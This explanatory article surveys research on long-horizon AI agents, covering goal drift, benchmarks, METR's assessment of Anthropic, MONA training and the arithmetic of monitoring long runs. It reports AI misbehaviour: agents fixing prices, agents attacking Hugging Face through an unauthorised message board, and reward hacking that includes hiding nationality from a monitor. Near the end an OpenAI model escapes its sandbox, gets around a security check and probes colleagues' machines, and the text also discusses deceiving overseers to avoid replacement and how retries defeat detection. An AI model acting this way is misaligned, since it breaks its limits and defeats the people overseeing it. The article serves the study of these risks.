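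News articles and emails from employees and investors then pushed the agent toward the other goal over 30 simulated quarters, without directly instructing it to switch. The drift score was the drop in the share of money invested according to the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2.

When the instructions gave only the goal of maximising profits, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. With emissions as the goal, the scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. Scores fell significantly when the instructions also described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an order to ignore the other one. With these instructions, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

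The scores with the simpler instructions are hard to interpret because an email from an unhappy investor is arguably evidence of what the fund's owners want, and a human manager might change course too. The stricter instructions remove most of this ambiguity, which makes the test fairer.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found practically no drift over 30 steps. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison. They then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal of maximising profits, and had other models continue it from step 30 for another ten steps.

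Several models that hadn't drifted by themselves now did. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-235B generally took the fund further from its goal. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually seemed to identify the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively.

In a related test, agents had to reduce emissions temporarily and then return to maximising profits, and newer models again took over from GPT-4o-mini. Most of the newer models invested new money for profit but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget. They had understood the goal but hadn't undone their predecessor's work, which is a less worrying failure than adopting the predecessor's goal.

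Inherited drift matters for scaffolds that pass a job from one model to another, such as from a cheap model to an expensive one when the job gets difficult. How much it matters is unclear, because Menon and colleagues found that the effect of an inherited history depended strongly on the setting in a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room. They tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

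Pressure seems to cause drift more reliably than length does. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on programming tasks with instructions that conflicted with values such as privacy or security. The agents broke their instructions much more often when something in the environment appealed to those values. Violations also increased with the number of steps, but much less consistently.

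Recent agents can stay on their goal for hours when the job gives them little reason to leave it. In *3D GameDev Arena* (November 2026), agents built browser games over about a thousand model calls, and none drifted from the task even though the scaffold shortened their context several times. On large games, gpt-6.1-sol followed its original plan 100% of the time early on and 91.4% of the time in the last quarter. Nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal, and much of it was for features approved after the agent had written the plan. A monitor that treated every departure from the plan as drift would have raised many false alarms.

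### A simulated year in business

These failures have much more time to develop in Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs. An agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. In the original 2025 version, every model failed in some runs because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got into loops.

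Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delays. The headline score is an average over five runs, so it can hide an occasional failed run. For example, four runs that end with $14,000 and one that ends with nothing average $11,200, the same as five runs that each end with $11,200.

In August 2026, Andon Labs reported a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same San Francisco street. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The agents could email one another under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

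For comparison, Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy for a single machine in Vending-Bench 2 would make about $63,000 a year. Competition lowers what each machine can earn, so the gap between that estimate and the agents' balances doesn't show how much better the agents could have done. A low balance doesn't prove that an agent lost track of anything, since it could keep perfect records and still set bad prices. An agent can also raise its balance by fixing prices with competitors, which its owner might not want.

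### Remedies that researchers have tested

Developers often respond to these failures by changing the scaffold. To address lost information, Khanal and colleagues tested a scaffold that stored the agent's notes and showed them to the model at every step. On tasks that take people more than half an hour, six of the ten models did worse with the notes and four did about as well as before. Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71.

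They suggest that taking notes used up steps and that the growing notes filled the context. But each run ended after 120,000 tokens of input, so the agents probably had little history to lose. The result is a good reason not to add notes to tasks that fit in the context window. It is much weaker evidence against notes in runs that last for days, where the agent can't fit its whole history in context.

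Summaries are the usual alternative on very long runs. The agents in *3D GameDev Arena* kept their goals after the scaffold compressed their context several times, so summarising doesn't necessarily make an agent forget what it is doing. This doesn't measure how much summaries help, which would require comparing them with another way of handling the same history.

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They calculate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 80% to 93%, its success rate on short tasks. They didn't test this, and their calculation doesn't account for the fact that every piece has to succeed. With ten pieces, a 93% success rate on each would give 48% overall, lower than the 80% without splitting. Splitting could still help if something checks each piece and the agent can redo any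 that fail.

A checkpoint is a saved state that an agent can return to after a mistake. In Wang, Wen and colleagues' study, Claude judged that restoring the agent to just before its mistake would have been enough in 35 of 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. Nobody reran the agents to check this. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo its effects on other systems. If it made a payment after the checkpoint, it may pay again because the saved state has no record of the first payment.

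The evidence for external checks is stronger when software can do the checking. Albayaydh and colleagues describe TravelPlanner, a test in which a model plans a multi-day trip that must meet many requirements at once. GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time, and later reasoning models reached about 10%. Adding outside programs that verified the plans and pointed out faults raised the best result to about 65%. The same review describes a study of ten agents in which generating several attempts didn't reliably help, partly because the agents couldn't tell which attempt had worked.

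Many tasks have no such program to check them, so another model may have to. Claude judged that an independent reviewer could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 failed runs, more than any other kind of control could have. This estimate is optimistic because in many of those runs the agent already had the evidence and ignored it. A reviewer would have to do better, and the agent that called the gyms verified was itself a checker.

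Making agents follow their announced plans has had mixed results. It nearly doubled their success on simulated household tasks, as described earlier, but raised it by only eight points on software repairs. Clearer instructions take less effort and reduced drift in both trading studies. In Menon and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini recovered consistently from an inherited history when told explicitly that it had to use its entire budget, including existing holdings, but this instruction made little difference to most other models.

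The timing of a check also matters. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a check at the end may find a problem only after the agent has done a lot of work in the wrong direction. It proposes training a separate model to watch the agent as it works and correct it when it drifts. Drift can be hard to spot because each action can look reasonable by itself. A supervisor that intervenes too readily will interrupt useful changes of plan, such as those in the game builds, but if it waits until it is certain, it may act no sooner than a final check would.

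## Why longer horizons could make AI systems more dangerous

Longer horizons could make AI systems more dangerous in two ways. An agent that can complete longer tasks can complete more kinds of harmful task, whatever its goal. And a system that pursues outcomes far in the future has reason to gather resources and avoid interruption, even if its goal sounds harmless. METR measures the length of the tasks agents can complete but not how far into the future their goals extend, so rising time horizons can support the first claim without supporting the second.

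### Harms that take a lot of work

The capability argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some serious harms require a long series of dependent steps.
2. Agents have so far needed people to do or correct some of those steps, which limits the harm to what those people are able and willing to do.
3. The length of work that agents can finish without help is growing quickly.
4. If this continues, agents will become able to cause such harms without help.

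One harm of this kind is rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources, copy themselves and form a population that is hard to shut down. METR has tested models for the necessary skills since 2023. The steps depend on one another, since an agent that can rent a server but can't earn enough to keep paying for it will soon lose it.

Some serious harms take much less work. An agent with the wrong permissions can delete a company's customer records with one command, and a longer horizon adds little to that danger. The evidence that horizons are growing also comes mostly from software tests in which nobody works against the agent. OpenAI's agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's figures suggest, but if that gap stays the same size, it would only delay the danger.

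Agents might also be able to handle long projects sooner than their time horizons suggest. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, argued in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in early 2026 that work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. A month-long software project can be split into parts, such as a checkout page and an inventory panel, whereas several people can't usefully share the repair of one failing test because each edit depends on the last. If nearly all year-long projects are collections of shorter jobs, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it.

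Cotra doubts this would fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of hers proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would account for projects that divide easily. By that measure, some month-long attacks may need a horizon of only a few days.

### When a 10% chance is enough

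An agent with a low success rate can still be dangerous if it can keep trying after it fails. If an agent has a 10% chance of completing an attack and makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the defenders notice the first failure and lock the agent out, its chance stays at 10%.

Most cases fall somewhere between these. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds and d the chance that someone notices a failed try and stops the agent for good. The chance of success within n tries is then

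p(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q), where q = (1 − p)(1 − d)

For p = 10% and n = 20, this gives the following results.

| Chance of noticing each failure | Chance that the attack eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Detecting one in ten failed attempts reduces an agent's chance of eventually succeeding more than halving its ability would. If its chance of success per try fell from 10% to 5% and no failures were detected, it would still succeed at least once in 20 tries 64% of the time. An agent can fail any number of times without being noticed when it is decrypting a stolen file on its own computer, but probably not when it is moving money out of a bank.

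Retries help even more if the agent can repeat individual stages. An attack with ten stages, each with an 80% chance of success, works 11% of the time. If the agent can try each stage up to three times without being detected, the success rate rises to 92%. A fairly unreliable agent could therefore complete a long attack if it can tell when a stage has failed.

These figures assume that tries are independent, but METR's repeated runs usually aren't. If a 10% success rate means that an agent always beats one target in ten and never beats the others, 20 tries against the same target still give it only a 10% chance of success. Trying 20 different targets would give it an 88% chance of beating at least one. Independence therefore matters most for a defender who has something an attacker particularly wants, because that attacker would keep trying the same target.

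Estimates of what a model can do on long tasks can depend heavily on whether it must succeed reliably or only some of the time. According to Planned Obsolescence, METR's suite had 19 software tasks that should take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. The lower figure is more useful for deciding whether to delegate work, but the higher one is a better guide to harms where failed attempts have no consequences.

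### Horizons in risk assessments

A short horizon is a simple argument for safety, because an agent that usually fails tasks that take a few hours probably can't complete a harmful project that takes months. In August 2025, METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose catastrophic risks from self-improvement, rogue replication or sabotage of AI companies. That November, it reached the same conclusion about self-improvement and rogue replication for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

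Evaluators also need to know how long such a conclusion will hold. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to regularly assess whether the AI industry as a whole is at near-term risk of losing control of its systems, using both extrapolation and tests of the most advanced models.

Suppose a harmful project takes a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours. GPT-5's original 50% horizon, two hours and 17 minutes, was 6.2 doublings short of that. Agents would reach a 167-hour horizon in about three and a half years if the horizon doubled every seven months, and in less than two years if it doubled every 3.6 months.

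A 50% horizon that looks safely short leaves a much smaller margin if a 10% chance of success is already too high. With the slope of 0.4 calculated for Claude Opus 4.5, an agent's success rate falls to 10% on tasks about 45 times as long as its 50% horizon. If the same slope applied to GPT-5, it would have had a 10% chance of success on tasks of about 100 hours. No task in METR's suite was that long, so this is an extrapolation.

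In May 2026, METR published a pilot Frontier Risk Report on whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside the companies' control. METR sorted its findings into means, motive and opportunity, and a time horizon is evidence only about means. An agent that can do a month's work may have no motive to cause harm, or no opportunity to do so unnoticed. As horizons grow, assessors can rely less on agents being incapable of causing harm, so they need better evidence about motive and opportunity.

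AI research gets special attention in these assessments because it could speed up everything else. If agents do more of the research, a more capable model arrives sooner and can do more of the next round. Each round also leaves less time to check that a model is safe. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

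In a May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. In August, Anthropic again said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold and invited METR to look into the claim.

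### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR researchers spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, and they conducted about 15 interviews. In a report published on 5 November, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

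Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's threshold is two years' progress in one year, or a factor of 2, which lies inside that interval, so the scores alone can't show whether the company has crossed it. Cotra, who read METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy, thinks the company has. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration.

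METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace with AI assistance and would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without it.

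METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, not by making fully autonomous contributions. Researchers can speed up AI development by giving agents many short tasks and checking the results, well before any agent can run a research project. The capability argument leaves out this risk because it assumes that the danger begins when agents can do long chains of work alone. Time horizons therefore give poor warning of it. However, METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

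This result calls for caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and because METR thinks the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The result also depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave those answers very little weight.

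METR also saw no clear evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. It had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the project and wasn't confident in that conclusion.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

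Mother Jones reports that critics question METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. During the project, one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies, and it now requires anyone in that position to withdraw from the work. The article also says that OpenAI published richer data on its own research and found that its models' progress on a similar measure had sped up only slightly. OpenAI's result doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, but it makes it riskier to assume that progress has doubled in speed across the industry.

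### Forecasts that use these measurements

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's assessment in its latest forecast of when AI systems will take over AI research. Mowshowitz quotes one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, who moved his median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters all now expect such a system in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks the superhuman researcher is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027.

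These forecasters say METR's assessment influenced them more than any other source, so much of the change depends on one heavily redacted report about one company. Naam objects that both the original *AI 2027* scenario and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the research tasks agents can do in practice. If he is right, the dates are too early even if METR measured Anthropic's benchmark scores correctly.

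Forecasters have also underestimated how fast horizons would grow. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on software tasks like METR's would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The following month, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her prediction to more than 100 hours. She left her estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of that year at 10%, because she thought agents were still worse than people at research judgment and creativity.

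### Why distant goals give a reason to resist control

The incentive argument doesn't start from what an agent can finish. It goes as follows:

1. A system chooses its actions by how well they promote some outcome over a long period.
2. For almost any such outcome, more money, computing power and access would help, while being shut down or given a new goal would hurt.
3. A sufficiently capable system can work this out and find ways to act on it.
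4. Such a system has reason to gain resources and avoid interruption, even if nobody gave it those aims.

Suppose a program invests a pension fund and scores every action by its effect on the fund's value in thirty years. The trustees plan to replace it next year with a program that will spend more of the fund on current pensioners, which would lower that value. If hiding the fund's true position from the trustees would prevent the replacement, it would score better than reporting honestly, even for a program with no fear of being switched off.

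In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues apply this reasoning to what they call long-term planning agents. They argue that agents trained by reinforcement learning, and long-term planning agents in general, have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. Their warning concerns sufficiently capable agents, since a weak one might have the same incentive but no way to act on it.

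Cohen and colleagues also argue that tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies. If a test gives a very capable agent a real chance to escape control, running the test is dangerous. If it doesn't, the agent has nothing to gain from misbehaving, so good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance. An agent that recognises tests can also behave well only during them. METR reported in 2025 that models were becoming more aware of being evaluated, which supports part of this concern but doesn't show that the models had long-term goals to hide.

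Because of this problem, Cohen and colleagues propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build one. A regulator would have to decide which systems count, and couldn't use METR's time horizon to tell which agents have distant goals.

*Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the series of actions they carry out autonomously instead. Regulators could observe these actions more easily than a goal. But the rule would cover the week-long encyclopedia translation and might miss the pension program if the program made only one decision.

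Long tasks can create some of the same incentives without a distant goal. Suppose an agent could spend *a* days getting extra computing power that would make the rest of its work *r* times as fast. A job of *T* days would then take *a* + *T*/*r* days, so the detour saves time if

*T* > *ar* / (*r* − 1)

If a detour to get more computing power takes a day and doubles the agent's speed, it saves time on any job that would otherwise take more than two days. An agent that needs only an afternoon to fix an invoicing program would gain nothing from it, but one with 30 days of work would finish 14 days sooner. The detour is good planning if the agent may request the computing power, but if it would have to take it without permission, the time saved gives it a reason to break the rules. That reason lasts only until the job ends, so the incentive is weaker than it would be for a system with a 30-year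 goal.

An incident in July 2026 shows that dangerous behaviour doesn't require distant goals. METR describes how OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Mother Jones presents the attack as an example of models putting a good evaluation score ahead of what their designers wanted. On that account, the agents carried out a long attack for a goal that ended with the test.

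### Whether training on long tasks produces long-term goals

Developers increasingly train agents on long tasks, and it is unclear whether this also gives them long-term goals. In reinforcement learning, training favours actions that increase a sum of present and later rewards:

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the current step, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. If *γ* is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing. An agent trained for long tasks has to give distant rewards enough weight, or it will never learn to prepare for them.

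Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proved in *MONA* that an agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the run, meaning that it could achieve a higher total reward if it controlled them directly. Longer runs therefore give training more opportunity to reinforce early steps that increase later reward, including steps that interfere with the checks on the agent's work.

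This proof covers only what happens before the run ends, so in its calculation an agent trained on week-long tasks gets no credit for anything that happens in the following month. The agent might learn simply to finish assigned work, or it might learn a broader habit of gaining resources that it carries into other situations. Both could earn high rewards in training, so a high score wouldn't show which one it had learned.

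Short training horizons don't guarantee short-term goals either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. They cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a system trained to optimise only its next action may still learn to pursue goals within the text it is working on. A developer might also train a persistent character into a model, and that character might pursue aims that reinforcement learning never rewarded.

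Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, are sceptical that systems become consistent goal-seekers by default. They argue that a language model is not an optimiser before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train it to act as one. Consistently optimising one fixed goal is a vanishingly small share of the ways a complex system could behave, but this is not very reassuring, because training doesn't pick a system at random. Developers already produce systems that write working software on purpose, though these are also a tiny share of all possible systems.

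### Inconsistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether models fail consistently. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. One that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have the same average squared error, but only the first always errs in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

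Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance between attempts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked a question about being disconnected.

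Models usually reason longer on harder questions, which could by itself explain why longer reasoning is more incoherent. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer half was still substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. But when they gave models a larger reasoning allowance, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a symptom of uncertainty, which could make a model both write more and answer less consistently.

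Larger models were not reliably more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this result was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving toward it.

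Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the incentive argument is weaker, because it assumes a system that keeps acting toward the same distant outcome. Their conclusion is less reassuring about capability, because when failures vary from run to run, another try may succeed, which helps anyone who can easily retry an attack.

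Flexible behaviour can also score as incoherent on this measure. A chess player who always wants to win may open differently in every game. An agent that always tried to avoid shutdown, but chose a different method each time, could score as highly incoherent if an evaluator compared only the methods. To detect a consistent goal, an evaluator would have to compare the likely results of the agent's actions. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with well-defined answers because bias is hard to define without them, and they say that finding hidden goals remains important.

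The researchers also believe that the training goals for their tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. Reward hacking is an example, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted for days. The share of error from variance also doesn't measure how much harm a system could do. If 95% of a model's errors are random but harmless, the consistent 5% could still be harmful. The study is good evidence about how several 2025 models got questions and software repairs wrong, but weak evidence about whether a much more capable agent could hold to a harmful plan.

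### Training that looks only one step ahead

If long-range rewards create dangerous incentives, developers could train agents without them. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is one way to do this. At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

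Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through several actions that wouldn't work separately. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. When trained with MONA instead, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

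In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

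One experiment used a simple grid game and varied how far ahead the agent optimised. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. With a short optimisation horizon, the agent pushed in one box as intended, but with a longer one it learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for extra reward. This is fairly direct evidence that a longer training horizon can produce tampering, though only in a toy setting. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each.

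MONA limits what an agent can learn to what its overseer can appreciate in advance. It therefore excludes brilliant strategies as well as harmful ones when people can't see where they lead. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have scored that move badly, so an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it.

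The overseer must also judge actions without seeing their results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden messages about nationality came back. For an agent repairing the invoicing program, the overseer must score each edit by whether it looks useful, not by whether the report eventually prints correctly, which gives up the easily obtained and reliable feedback that programming offers.

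MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. It also leaves the agent with an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they think better monitoring is enough. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. Those systems' unexpected strategies would also be the most valuable, so if only one developer adopted MONA, it could fall behind its competitors.

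## Overseeing agents during long runs

A supervisor can check an agent that takes ten actions by reading all ten. An agent that works overnight may take thousands, and harm may come from a combination of actions that each look harmless. Suppose an agent repairing an invoicing program copies failing records, which include customers' names, into a file. Hours later, it uploads that file to a public forum to ask about an error. A reviewer who sees only the upload can't tell that the file contains the names.

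Long runs also reach situations that short tests don't. A fifty-hour run shows what an agent does on its second day, when the obvious approaches have failed and the scaffold has summarised the agent's instructions several times. Fifty one-hour tests don't show this, even though they give evaluators the same amount of activity to study.

There is little research on overseeing agents during long runs. Chen and colleagues kept 1,419 papers from their first search for work on long-horizon agents, and only ten were about the oversight of long runs or the theory of why long tasks fail. The most detailed accounts come from AI companies, which choose what to publish about their own safeguards.

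### How long deployed agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn takes about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter.

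Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It contrasts the length of agents' turns with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. The contrast is weak evidence, because METR's figure measures how long the tasks take humans, not how long the agent works. Anthropic's data on its own staff are more relevant. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes.

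Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. It asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions approve all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

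Anthropic takes this to suggest that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary, so it argues against rules that require a person to approve every action. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder jobs. Interruptions also don't show that users notice dangerous behaviour. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

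Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This lets people redirect it without watching all the time, but it works only if the agent recognises when it should ask.

Anthropic had Claude assess nearly a million individual tool calls made by agents that other companies built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic had no reliable way to link the calls into complete runs, so it couldn't detect harm that builds up over several actions.

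### The arithmetic of false alarms

If people can't read every action, software has to decide which ones they should see. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions. If its alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* actions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Actions in the run | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 |
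| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% | 10 |

If every alarm stops the agent until someone responds, a user who leaves a 1,000-action job running overnight has a 63% chance of finding it stopped in the morning. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a monitor that wrongly flags only about one in 19,500 harmless actions. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful actions.

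False alarms also use up reviewers' time. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful and every run has 1,000 actions. The monitor would wrongly flag about 630 harmless runs for each harmful one. A monitor that judged each run as a whole and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would flag only about ten. A whole-run monitor may not be that accurate, because a long run is harder to judge than a single action, but its false alarms don't automatically increase with the number of actions.

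In practice, alarms are unlikely to be independent. If a harmless but unusual tool sets off the monitor ten times in a row whenever it is used, the false alarms will affect about a tenth as many runs as the same number spread across separate runs. Long runs can also make detection easier. If a harmful run contains five suspicious actions and the monitor has an independent 30% chance of flagging each, it has an 83% chance of flagging at least one. A longer run doesn't make detection easier when every action looks acceptable by itself.

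### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. When OpenAI let some staff use it, it behaved in ways the company's tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post the results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. To do so, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it was running in, and then posted its method. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

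In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check blocked it, the model got around the check in several steps and wrote that it was trying to do so. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking individual actions isn't enough, because a series of acceptable-looking steps can have a result that nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. A new monitor reads the whole run so far. It can pause the run and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm is false.

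To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgment seems generous given two of the missed cases. In one, the model explored other computers assigned to its user and tried unsuccessfully to get into those of other employees, without a good reason. In the other, it tried to stop every process it was allowed to stop on the machine, and failed only because the command timed out.

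The test is encouraging but limited. OpenAI tested the safeguards on the same incidents that had led it to build them, and the model didn't always repeat its misconduct in the replays. OpenAI gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since been adjusting them to interrupt people less.

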